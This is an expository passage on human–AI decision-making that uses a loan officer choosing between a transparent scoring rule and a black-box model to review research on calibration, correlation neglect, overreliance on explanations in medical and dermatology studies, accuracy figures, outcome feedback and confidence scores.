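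The analysis also assumes unlimited data, which in effect makes the two kinds of model equally accurate. At the bank, the black box is five points more accurate, and the officer sees both models' predictions instead of just one. A second prediction can make a real officer's decisions worse, although it cannot hurt the person in the proof, who is assumed to combine evidence perfectly.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the officer's evidence is independent of the model's, given the true outcome. The officer and both models may all be relying on the same missed payment. Varshney and colleagues expect their main conclusion to hold without independence, but they do not prove it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a person wrongly treats overlapping evidence as independent, a mistake economists call correlation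 neglect.

One of their examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, she has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag her and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both relied on the same X-ray and read it in exactly the same way, the second flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's flag as confirmation would then be far too confident.

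Amin and colleagues show that, for many common measures of error, the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly, so advice can make decisions less accurate. In their model of a person who neglects the overlap between her information and the AI's, advice always helps when the overlap is small. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is large, she does best either to decide alone or to let the AI decide, depending on how good the AI is.

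The loan officer has to keep track of two models as well as her own evidence. If she notices the missed payment, sees that the scoring rule subtracts a point for it, and takes the rule's prediction as a second reason to expect default, she has counted one fact twice. She can see this overlap in the rule, but she cannot easily check whether the black box has also used the missed payment.

### When the prediction is a number

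If the models predict a number, a person can beat both by averaging their predictions, even without knowing which model is better. Suppose a house will sell for $100,000, and two models predict $90,000 and $106,000. The average is $98,000, which is off by $2,000, while the models are off by $10,000 and $6,000. The average is closer because the models' errors lie on opposite sides of the true price and partly cancel. If the predictions had been $106,000 and $110,000, the average would have been $108,000, which is less accurate than the better model's prediction.

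In a single case, the average beats both predictions if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Over many cases, the gain depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the models' typical errors (the root mean square), and ρ the correlation between them. If neither model is too high or too low on average, the typical error of the simple average is:

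$$s_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

If two models have typical errors of $10,000 and $6,000 and their errors are uncorrelated, the simple average of their predictions has a typical error of about $5,800, only slightly better than the better model alone. The average's typical error rises to $7,000 if the correlation is 0.5 and falls to about $4,400 if it is minus 0.5. Giving the better model more weight helps. If the errors are uncorrelated, giving it about three quarters of the weight reduces the typical error to about $5,100.

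To weight two models well, a person has to know how their errors relate. Byun and Wilder analyse this for one human estimate and one AI estimate of the same quantity, and the mathematics would be the same for two models. If the person knows exactly how both estimates relate to the truth, she can gain from any second estimate that adds new information. If she knows only a minimum for the second estimate's correlation with the truth, she can still guarantee a gain when the two errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, she can guarantee a gain only when the correlation between them is small enough relative to the first estimate's error and the second estimate's minimum correlation with the truth.

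The loan officer could average the models' probabilities and predict whichever outcome comes out above 50%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can make her less accurate than either model, even if both are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the applicants it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. If such a rule never does worse than the least accurate model, it must essentially always follow the same model. It can safely switch when another model gives a probability of 0% or 100%, because a calibrated model is never wrong when it is certain.

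Consider 200 loans, divided as follows.

| Black box's chance of repayment | Transparent model's chance of repayment | Loans | Borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Both models are calibrated, and each is right in 150 cases, or 75%. In the 20 conflicts, the models' average probability of repayment is 65%. If the officer relied on this average, she would predict repayment every time and be wrong every time, which would lower her accuracy to 70%. Following the more confident model would have the same result. If she predicted default in every conflict, she would be right in 80% of all cases, but she could learn to do that only from the outcomes of past conflicts.

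## Using the transparent model's visible reasoning

When the loan officer reads the scoring rule, she can see, for instance, that it predicts repayment because the plumber has banked there for years and has no missed payment on file for the past year. These reasons might make the prediction more convincing, or she might find that a step is wrong for this plumber, perhaps because a missed payment never reached his file.

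Only the second effect makes her more accurate. The officer who gets 115 of the 150 conflicts right sides with the rule in 30 conflicts where it is right and 15 where it is wrong. She follows the black box in the other 105, and it is right in 85 of them. Suppose she finds the rule's reasons persuasive in one in five of those 105, equally often whichever model is right. She then switches to the rule 21 times, 17 of them mistakenly, and her total falls to 102. Now suppose instead that she checks the rule before siding with it. She finds a real fault in 9 of the 15 conflicts where it is wrong, and imagines a fault in 3 of the 30 where it is right. She follows the black box in those 12 conflicts, and her total rises to 121.

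Being persuaded by the rule's reasons lowers her accuracy so much because the rule is the less accurate model. If every plausible reason persuaded her, she would side with the rule in all 150 conflicts and be right in 50 of them.

Researchers have tested visible reasoning in two main ways. Some experiments give everyone similar predictions but show only some people how a transparent model reaches them. Others use a black box and vary the explanation added to it. Both kinds measure how people use one model's predictions, so neither by itself shows how people choose between two models that disagree.

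### Missing a mistake in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports an early test of a transparent model, from 2018. In its four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the formula, while the rest saw the model as a black box. The shorter version of the formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

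In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, so in that sense they understood it. (Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for their readable models four years later.)

The last apartments in the test were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula raises the price for extra bathrooms however few bedrooms there are, so its prediction was too high, and anyone looking at the formula could have worked out why. Yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model estimated the price less accurately than people without one, and those who could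 see the formula did worse than those who couldn't.

The later experiments suggest that, as the researchers believed, the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, people priced all the apartments before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, half of the participants saw a red message warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but the difference was no longer significant among those who got the warning. The fourth experiment also weakens a rival explanation, that people who could predict the model's high price got stuck on their own guess, because nobody had to guess the model's price.

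Seeing more detail seems to have made people worse at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features of the longer formula did worst at both. The researchers had not set out to test this, but it is a reason to keep a scoring rule short.

The researchers had found the formula's weakness by reading it. They saw how much it added to the price for a bathroom and chose the odd apartments to exploit that. But they were looking for places where the formula would fail, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. A bank could do the same kind of search in advance by having someone go through the five lines of the scoring rule and give the officers a list of which applicants it is likely to misjudge. A conflict with the black box might, a little like the red message, prompt the officer to look harder at the plumber's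 file, but it would not show her what to look for.

In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had been using the two-feature formula gave first estimates close to its predictions before they had seen those predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the formula and were pricing apartments with it. After using the scoring rule for some years, the officer might likewise be doing little more than reproducing its score when she judges an applicant, so her agreement with the rule would be weak evidence that it is right.

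This evidence comes from laypeople doing a single task, with only a handful of unusual apartments. The harm disappeared when people made their own estimates first or saw a one-line warning, so it probably depends a good deal on what the screen shows and in what order. The evidence still counts against the assumption that people who are able to notice a mistake will notice it.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

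Employees who know their business well may instead find too much wrong with a readable model. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where staff decide how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared a transparent model with a black box that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more of the black box's recommendations and made better decisions with it.

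To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. From the interviews they developed the idea of overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a transparent model's recommendation because they believe they understand a complex process better than they do. For example, an employee might see that the model relies on last month's sales, remember that it rained for most of the month, and raise the shipment, even though the rain may have made little difference to sales. The employee could not have reasoned this way about the black box's recommendation, because the black box doesn't show what it relies on.

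The interviews make this explanation plausible but do not establish the cause, because they were held afterward to explain a surprising result. From the interviews, DeStefano and colleagues also suggest that staff may accept a black box more readily if colleagues they respect helped develop and test it, an effect they call social proofing. Some of the black box's advantage may therefore have come from staff's respect for the colleagues who worked on it. A colleague's endorsement is a reason to trust the model in general, but it does not help an officer tell one conflict from another.

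Imagined faults would probably do less damage at the bank, because a loan officer who rejects the scoring rule can follow the black box, while an employee who rejects a recommended shipment has to come up with another figure. If the loan officer imagined a fault in a third of the 45 conflicts in which she sides with the rule, equally often whether it was right or wrong, she would lose 10 correct decisions and avoid 5 mistakes, so her total would fall from 115 to 110. If she imagined a fault every time, she would be right in 100 conflicts, the same as the black box. If she trusted the rule more than it deserved, her total could fall as low as 50.

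In a later study, *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) also varied a transparent model and compared the decisions people made with it to those they made with a black box. They found overreliance, which they defined as any reliance beyond what the available information justified. By that definition, a person can overrely on a prediction that turns out to be right. The study also accounted for people's prior beliefs. This matters because an officer who already thinks that missed payments predict default will agree with a rule that subtracts a point for them, even if the rule has not influenced her.

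Researchers found that transparent models can lead to overreliance, and that the extent varied between models they would consider equally interpretable. They concluded that transparency is currently counterproductive for getting people to rely on models appropriately. The variation also suggests that something besides readability affects overreliance, so a bank cannot assume that results from one rule will hold for another that is equally readable.

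The fashion staff relied too little on a readable model, while the people in the later study relied on one too much. Experience may explain the difference, because the staff could compare the model's reasoning with their own opinions about stores and products, and someone new to a subject has fewer opinions to compare it with. The studies did not test this directly.

### Explanations that persuade in both directions

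Two recent experiments instead varied an added explanation written by a language model. Such text is even easier to read than a formula, but an added explanation is not a transparent model.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student decided which of five drugs to prescribe in 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In each case, the students spread 100 percentage points over the five drugs, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and then spread the points again. About half of them also saw the model's reasoning. The recommendations were right 73% of the time, while the students had scored about 62% alone on similar questions.

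When the recommendation was right, students who saw no reasoning ended up putting 87.4 points on the correct drug, and students who saw the reasoning put 93.7. When the recommendation was wrong, the figures were 14.3 and 9.4. Seeing the reasoning therefore helped by 6.3 points when the model was right and hurt by 4.9 when it was wrong. Because the model was right far more often, students who saw the reasoning still did 3.3 points better on average.

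The results for students who first disagreed with the model are closer to the officer's problem. If the student first favoured a wrong drug and the model recommended the right one, the explanation raised the final figure for the correct drug from 74.6 to 88.4 points. If the student was right and the model wrong, the explanation lowered that figure from 35.7 to 21.3. The explanation therefore moved students about 14 points towards the model's answer in both cases. If students had been finding faults in the model's reasoning, they should have moved less when the model was wrong. An equal shift towards the adviser's answer in both cases helps only if the adviser is right in more than half of the conflicts, and the scoring rule is right in a third of them.

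Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. They assume the first part in their mathematical model. To support the second, they calculated how accurate a student would have to believe the adviser was for the change in her points to make sense. With explanations, this implied accuracy was 88% when the advice was right and 79% when it was wrong, while the adviser's actual accuracy was 73%.

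They also report that explanations increased the size of students' revisions nearly three times as much for wrong advice as for right advice, and take this to mean that students failed to tell good advice from bad. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who already agree with right advice have little left to revise, so an explanation has more room to change their minds when the advice is wrong.

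To test whether people are more careful when they can see that a model is uncertain, Khanna and colleagues showed some students two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other, and showed the rest a single recommendation. When the model was wrong, explanations lowered the points students put on the correct drug by 6.6 in the first group and 3.1 in the second. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing the uncertainty made explanations more harmful. However, the students who saw probabilities had more points to lose, since without an explanation they put 18.2 on the correct drug, compared with 10.4 for the others. With an explanation they still put more on it, 11.6 compared with 7.3.

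A larger study found the same pattern in people judging photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published it on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The preprint is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The published version has the same main figures as the preprint, according to *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article in the trade publication DHInsights.

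In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanoma or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs both with and without an AI's help. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level, and three groups also saw one of three explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from people's unaided judgements, in percentage points.

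| Added to the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the regions that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong, as we would expect if the displays persuaded people to follow the AI.

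Columbia DBMI's account reports a 13% gain and a 21% loss for written explanations, but most of each effect comes from the prediction itself. Compared with a prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. The AI was right in ten of twelve cases, so the text produced a net gain of about 3 points. If the effects stayed the same size, the text would do net harm with any model that was right less than about 58% of the time, which again includes the scoring rule when it disagrees with the black box.

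Even with this help, people were right only 75.8% of the time on average, up from 69.7% without the AI. They would have reached 83.3% by always accepting its prediction.

Xu and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to rate the explanations. When the AI was right, laypeople followed it more with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, and this advantage was clearer among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that vague or generic explanations convinced non-experts more. If so, people can't reliably judge whether a prediction is right by how convincing its explanation feels.

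### Conflicts between dermatologists and an AI

Few studies measure how explanations affect the people who read them. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to images of skin cancer. Only three of those studies looked at human performance or confidence.

A 2024 exchange in *Nature Communications* about a skin cancer study gives counts of conflicts. In the study, 109 physicians diagnosed the same lesions several times, at least two weeks apart, first alone and later with different amounts of help. The AI's explanations imitated the way dermatologists explain a diagnosis, and the study compared the AI with and without these added explanations.

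Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, counted 359 diagnoses in which the AI was right and the physician had at first been wrong. The final diagnosis was still wrong in 170 of them (47%) when physicians saw only the AI's prediction and in 160 (45%) when they also saw explanations, so the explanations prevented few of these errors.

This small gain covers only the conflicts in which the AI was right. In another 146 conflicts, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and with explanations 64 of those ended in error. A physician who accepts the AI's view more readily will correct more of her own mistakes but also abandon more correct diagnoses. The ten avoided errors therefore do not show whether explanations helped across all conflicts.

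When they had explanations, the physicians were right in 281 of the 505 conflicts, or 56%. If they had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 359, or 71%. They overruled it in 56% of the conflicts where it was wrong and 45% of those where it was right, so they were about 1.3 times as likely to overrule it when it was wrong. To beat the AI on these conflicts, they needed to be almost 2.5 times as likely. They had some ability to tell wrong predictions from right ones, but not nearly enough, even with explanations in their own professional language.

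Fifteen physicians were more accurate than the AI, but they made more errors when they used it. Over 205 diagnoses, their errors rose from 26 without the AI to 38 with the AI and its explanations. Part of that rise may be chance, since people picked for a good score in one round tend to score lower in the next. But these are the physicians one would most expect to catch the AI's mistakes, and in 12 of the 26 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they changed to the wrong diagnosis.

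### The knowledge needed to check a reason

Xu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion about expertise. In the second part of their study, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. When the AI was wrong, its prediction hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts use the same explanation to form an opinion. Expertise therefore determines whether an explanation helps people find errors or persuades them.

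The physicians had very little accuracy to lose, though, because their first diagnosis, made without the AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. Accepting a wrong suggestion can't make a physician less accurate if they would have missed the diagnosis anyway. To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were deferential. But they counted anyone who gave right answers only when the AI was right as deferential. That would include someone who ignored the AI and found the photographs it got wrong too hard.

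Khanna and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The AI's explanations hurt their more competent students most when the students were suitably unsure of themselves and the AI was wrong, lowering their performance by 12.4 points. These students more often had a right answer to give up. So the students may look more vulnerable than the physicians because they had more right answers to lose. Neither study settles whether expertise protects people.

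Written explanations also didn't clearly help the physicians find errors. The AI's prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI. That could help an officer who overrules the black box only when she feels sure.

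Checking a reason may also fail to expose a wrong diagnosis because the reason itself can be true. In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for melanoma, giving as a reason that one half of the mole did not match the other. A layperson could confirm this from the photograph and accept the diagnosis. But harmless moles of this kind can be lopsided too, and the layperson would not know how common this is in them compared with melanomas.

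The officer can have the same difficulty with the scoring rule. She can confirm that the plumber has banked there for years. But if long-standing customers who have recently become self-employed default about as often as anyone else, the line is misleading even though it is accurate about the plumber.

Because the rule's five lines are the whole computation, the officer can test whether a wrong entry matters by correcting it and adding up the points again, which a written explanation would not let her do. Suppose she discovers that the plumber did miss a payment last year. If taking off the point changes the prediction to default, the models no longer disagree. If the rule still predicts repayment, the mistake does not explain the disagreement. Having to show that an error changes the prediction gives her some protection against overconfidence in the faults she finds. She cannot use the test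 to decide how much weight to give something the five lines leave out, such as the loss of the plumber's largest customer.

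## Using accuracy figures, feedback and confidence

The loan officer may also know how accurate each model has been, how her earlier cases turned out, and how confident each model is in its prediction about the plumber. All of this information can help her, but it is easy to misread when the models disagree.

Suppose the bank has told her that the black box is right in 85% of cases and the scoring rule in 80%. To work out how often the black box is right when the two disagree, she also needs to know how often they disagree.

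The two figures do set a minimum, which the black box reaches if the models never fail on the same case. With two possible answers, the minimum is the scoring rule's share of the models' combined errors, here 20 out of 35, or 57%. If *e* stands for a model's error rate:

$$b \geq \frac{e_{\text{transparent}}}{e_{\text{transparent}} + e_{\text{black box}}}$$

If the black box were 95% accurate and the transparent model 75%, the black box would be right in at least 25 out of 30 disagreements, or 83%. A wide gap in overall accuracy is therefore good evidence for the black box when the two disagree. She can learn little from a narrow gap, because the black box could be right in anywhere from just over half to 100% of disagreements.

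The bank could tell her that the black box was right in 100 of the last 150 cases where the two models disagreed. Experiments on how people use accuracy figures have mostly shown participants other kinds of figures.

### Accuracy for a group of similar cases

Pan and colleagues' interpretable companion comes with more specific figures. It is a list of if-then rules used alongside a finished black box. Each case goes to the first rule whose conditions it meets, and the user chooses between that rule's prediction and the black box's. The most accurate rules come first, so a user who accepts rules from further down the list gets readable predictions for more cases but loses more accuracy.

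An algorithm builds the list by trial and error. It starts with three rules and repeatedly adds, removes, swaps or replaces rules at random. It keeps changes that improve the list's score, and early in the search it also keeps some that don't. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the user relies on the rules, and *A*(*t*) the accuracy of the resulting mixture of rules and black box. Apart from a small penalty for each rule, the score is:

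$$\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt$$

This is the average accuracy over every possible value of *t*, which makes sense if the designer doesn't know how much users will value readable predictions. In the customer credit example, relying on the rules lowers accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on this average.

Pan and colleagues compared their rule lists with two other kinds, which other algorithms had built without access to the black box. When the black box was a random forest, their lists scored higher on seven of eight public datasets, usually beating the better alternative by about a point or less.

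One companion uses a survey about a child's life to predict whether the child will commit an offence. For each rule, Pan and colleagues report how accurate the rule and the black box are on the children the rule covers. The last column applies the formula above to those figures.

| Rule, in order | Share of children | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy | Black box's minimum accuracy on conflicts |
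|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends have never broken in to steal, child has been attacked with a weapon: no offence | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 50% |
| Boy who has tried smoking: offence | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 53% |
| Friends have not misused prescription drugs, child has not used hard drugs: no offence | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 54% |
| Friends have drunk alcohol, child has witnessed violence: offence | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 62% |

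Across all children, the rules are right about 88% of the time and the black box about 89%, but how much the choice between them matters depends on which rule applies to the child. Under the first rule, the two models are equally accurate, so each is right in half of their conflicts and it hardly matters which one a user follows. Under the last rule, the black box is right in at least 62% of conflicts, so a user would need a good reason to overrule it.

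(The first rule also looks wrong as printed. It is hard to believe that 84% of the children had been attacked with a weapon, so someone may have reversed the answer to that question. A reader can notice this only because the rule is readable.)

A bank could produce similar figures for its scoring rule by dividing past applicants into groups, such as employed and self-employed. But with those records, it could also count the conflicts in each group and report the officer's chances directly.

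### How much accuracy people give up for a readable model

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between rules and a black box, and excluded ten who failed validation questions. Most participants were students of computer science or business. Each person answered 12 questions about predictions of income, credit or reoffending, and each question gave an estimated accuracy for both the companion rule and the black box.

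About 80% of participants were willing to use the rule if they lost no more than 4% of the black box's accuracy. Roughly another 20% became unwilling when the loss reached 5%, but at least 30% still chose the rule when it reached 25%. Pan and colleagues conclude that people are strict about accuracy but differ so much that each user should make the choice herself.

These are relative losses, so choosing a scoring rule that is right 80% of the time over a black box that is right 85% of the time means a loss of 5.9%. Many of the participants might accept that. But when the two conflict, the scoring rule is right a third of the time and the black box two thirds. Choosing the rule then means a loss of 50%, twice the largest loss in the survey. Both percentages come from the same 50 extra wrong decisions. The first is calculated over all 1,000 cases, and the second over only the 150 conflicts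 where those decisions occur.

In the other 850 cases, both models make the same prediction, so an officer who values readable reasons can use the scoring rule's without losing accuracy. She gives up expected accuracy only when she sides with the rule in a conflict. The survey does not show how many people would do that, because Pan and colleagues did not report conflicts separately.

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer studied an earlier decision, an organisation's choice of which system to use. They asked 468 people recruited online to imagine making that choice. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent at all. The system would diagnose an eye disease, screen job applicants, score credit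 applications or select offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

The odds of people choosing a more accurate, less transparent system were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. From the regression coefficients Hunsicker and colleagues report, we estimate that among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the opaque system in medicine and 27% in credit scoring. About 26% would choose the fully transparent system in medicine and 39% in credit scoring.

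Half of the participants read that a system was accurate in, say, 95% of cases, and the other half that it made errors in 5%. The wording did not significantly affect which system they chose, although people who saw accuracy rates considered their chosen system slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more. Some participants also read that they alone were responsible for their decision and would have to justify it. These participants leaned towards the more accurate system. Hunsicker and colleagues did not interpret this effect because it was no longer significant after they excluded people who had misremembered the instruction.

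Field, framing and accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who said they generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who said they enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency. But participants reported these traits after choosing, so their choices may have influenced their answers. The choice was also hypothetical and the study took about seven minutes, while a real bank would have more information and more at stake.

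A person can reasonably choose the 75% system because she wants to be able to check it or explain its decisions. But if she had both that system and the 95% one, and they gave different answers, her preference for transparency would not help her tell which was right. By the formula above, the transparent system would be wrong in at least five of every six conflicts. People choosing a system weigh accuracy against other goals, but correctness matters much more when they choose between two answers. Experiments on choosing a system therefore provide little evidence about how well people choose between conflicting answers.

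### When quality information is partial or missing

An accuracy figure can also mislead when it comes from different cases than the ones people are deciding. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 330 people that included this problem. Participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each of 30 decisions themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems.

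The good systems gave the right answer 90% of the time. The others, known as lemons, were mostly wrong; the researchers' payoff calculations assume they were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. A third of the lemons had a high score because they had done well in tests despite learning from poor data. One group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's data and so could identify the good system with certainty.

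With six lemons in the pool, six systems had a high accuracy score, and four of those were good. A person who picked one of the six at random would be right about 65% of the time. With nine lemons, four systems had a high score but only one was good, so systems that scored about 90% would have an average accuracy of about 34%. The score was useful in both pools because every system with a low score was a lemon, but high scores overstated average accuracy.

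People who saw accuracy scores chose fewer lemons than people who saw only names, but delegated about as often. They earned 36 more coins per task when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six. Each correct answer paid 30 coins, so these gains amount to about 1.2 and 0.8 extra correct answers out of the ten decisions in a task. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

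People with full information got about three more answers in ten correct and so earned much more, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. They could see which system had 90% accuracy, while Erlei and colleagues had expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The researchers estimate that this reluctance to delegate cost participants around 20% of what they could have earned. They suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment did not test these.

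Unlike the participants, the officer sees both answers before she chooses. They had to delegate a decision before they saw the system's answer, so they could not notice a conflict or look for a reason to overrule the system. But the experiment gives her a reason to ask where the 85% comes from. If the bank measured it before a downturn, or only on salaried applicants, it may be a poor guide for a self-employed plumber applying today.

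### Learning from outcomes

Participants in the experiment with ten systems learned right after each decision whether it was correct, but their estimates of how many systems were lemons hardly improved. They guessed too high when lemons were rare and too low when lemons were common. The pool changed after every decision, so participants could not get to know any one system, but the overall proportion of lemons stayed the same, so they could have learned that.

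*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested outcome feedback with a single model. In two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first made an estimate alone, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimate. Some also saw the outcome after each case, and some saw a bar chart of the features that mattered most, either to the model in general or to that prediction. The model was a black box with about 79% accuracy, and the bar charts were explanations added to it. The study did not include a transparent model.

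The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice, or how far people moved their estimates towards the model's. Feedback on outcomes increased trust by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by about 0.1 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. The confidence intervals for feedback and charts overlap, which makes it less certain that feedback increased trust more, but its effect was more reliable.

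Feedback had a smaller effect on accuracy. It reduced people's errors by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could have been due to chance. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment.

Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. With feedback, they moved past the model's estimate in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and away from it in 7%, up from 3%. Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the study gives the example of someone who starts at 25%, sees a prediction of 50% and moves to 75%. Ahn and colleagues call this overtrust and think it helps explain why the extra trust improved accuracy so little.

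However, moving past the model can bring people closer to the outcome on average. Suppose a calibrated model gives a couple a 70% chance. The outcome counts as either 0% or 100%, so someone who answers 70% will be 42 points away on average, while someone who answers 100% will be only 30 points away. The study measured accuracy by this distance, so people gained accuracy by moving somewhat past the model. The bonus depended on the squared distance, though, which makes 70% the best answer. Moving away from a more accurate model is harder to defend.

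People were especially likely to give the model less weight when following it had just made their estimate worse. They then made larger errors on the next couple. A loan officer might react the same way after the black box wrongly predicted default for one applicant. But the black box is wrong in a third of conflicts, so a single error is no reason to trust it less. Even a run of 20 conflicts is a poor guide, because a black box that is right in two thirds of conflicts in the long run has about a 9% chance of being right in ten or fewer of 20. The bank's 150 conflicts are much better evidence than the loan officer's memory.

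Her feedback would also come more slowly and leave out many cases. A borrower may take years to repay or default. If she follows the black box and refuses the plumber, she will never learn whether he would have repaid, so she can discover that a prediction of default was wrong only by overruling it. The bank's records have a similar gap, because its 1,000 past loans include only applicants whom somebody approved. To estimate the black box's accuracy on applicants like the plumber, the bank needs enough cases in which it lent despite a prediction of default, and those borrowers may have been unusually strong in other ways.

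### Confidence in a single case

Many models give a probability with each prediction. Unlike an accuracy figure, this confidence score is about the individual applicant, so it could show the officer which conflicts are exceptions. It is only useful if higher confidence goes with being right more often. For a calibrated model, confidence equals the success rate:

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

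To check this, the bank can collect a model's past predictions made with about 90% confidence and count how many were right. If only 70% were right, the model is overconfident at that level.

The more confident model may be wrong even when both models are calibrated. Suppose the black box predicts with 55% confidence that the plumber will default, and the scoring rule predicts with 90% confidence that he will repay. The black box then gives him a 45% chance of repaying and the scoring rule a 90% chance, but these can't both be the repayment rate among applicants who receive this pair of scores. Calibration only means that each model's scores match the repayment rates among all the applicants who receive them, whatever the other model predicts. In the earlier example with 200 loans, the more confident of two calibrated models was wrong in every conflict.

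A loan officer can use past disagreements between the two models to decide which one to follow. Suppose the scoring rule predicts that an applicant will repay and the black box predicts a default. If 40 earlier applicants received similar pairs of scores and 28 of them repaid, the scoring rule was right in 70% of those cases, and the officer should follow it.

Without such records, she should at least compare each score with how common repayment is. At a lender where half of all borrowers repay, the scoring rule's 90% is strong evidence that the plumber will repay. If the two models' evidence were independent given the outcome, his chance of repaying based on both scores would be 88%. At a lender where 90% of borrowers repay, the scoring rule's 90% would only make him look like an average applicant. The black box's 45% would be more informative, and under the same assumption his chance based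 on both scores would be 45%. The officer should then side with the black box, even though its score is less confident.

A model that is calibrated over all cases can still be badly calibrated in conflicts, where the two models disagree. If the scoring rule always predicts the more likely outcome, its confidence is at least 50% in every conflict, but it is right in only a third of them. It is therefore overconfident in conflicts by at least 17 points on average. It is still calibrated overall because it is underconfident where the models agree. The bank would have to check calibration on conflicts separately before telling officers to rely on these scores.

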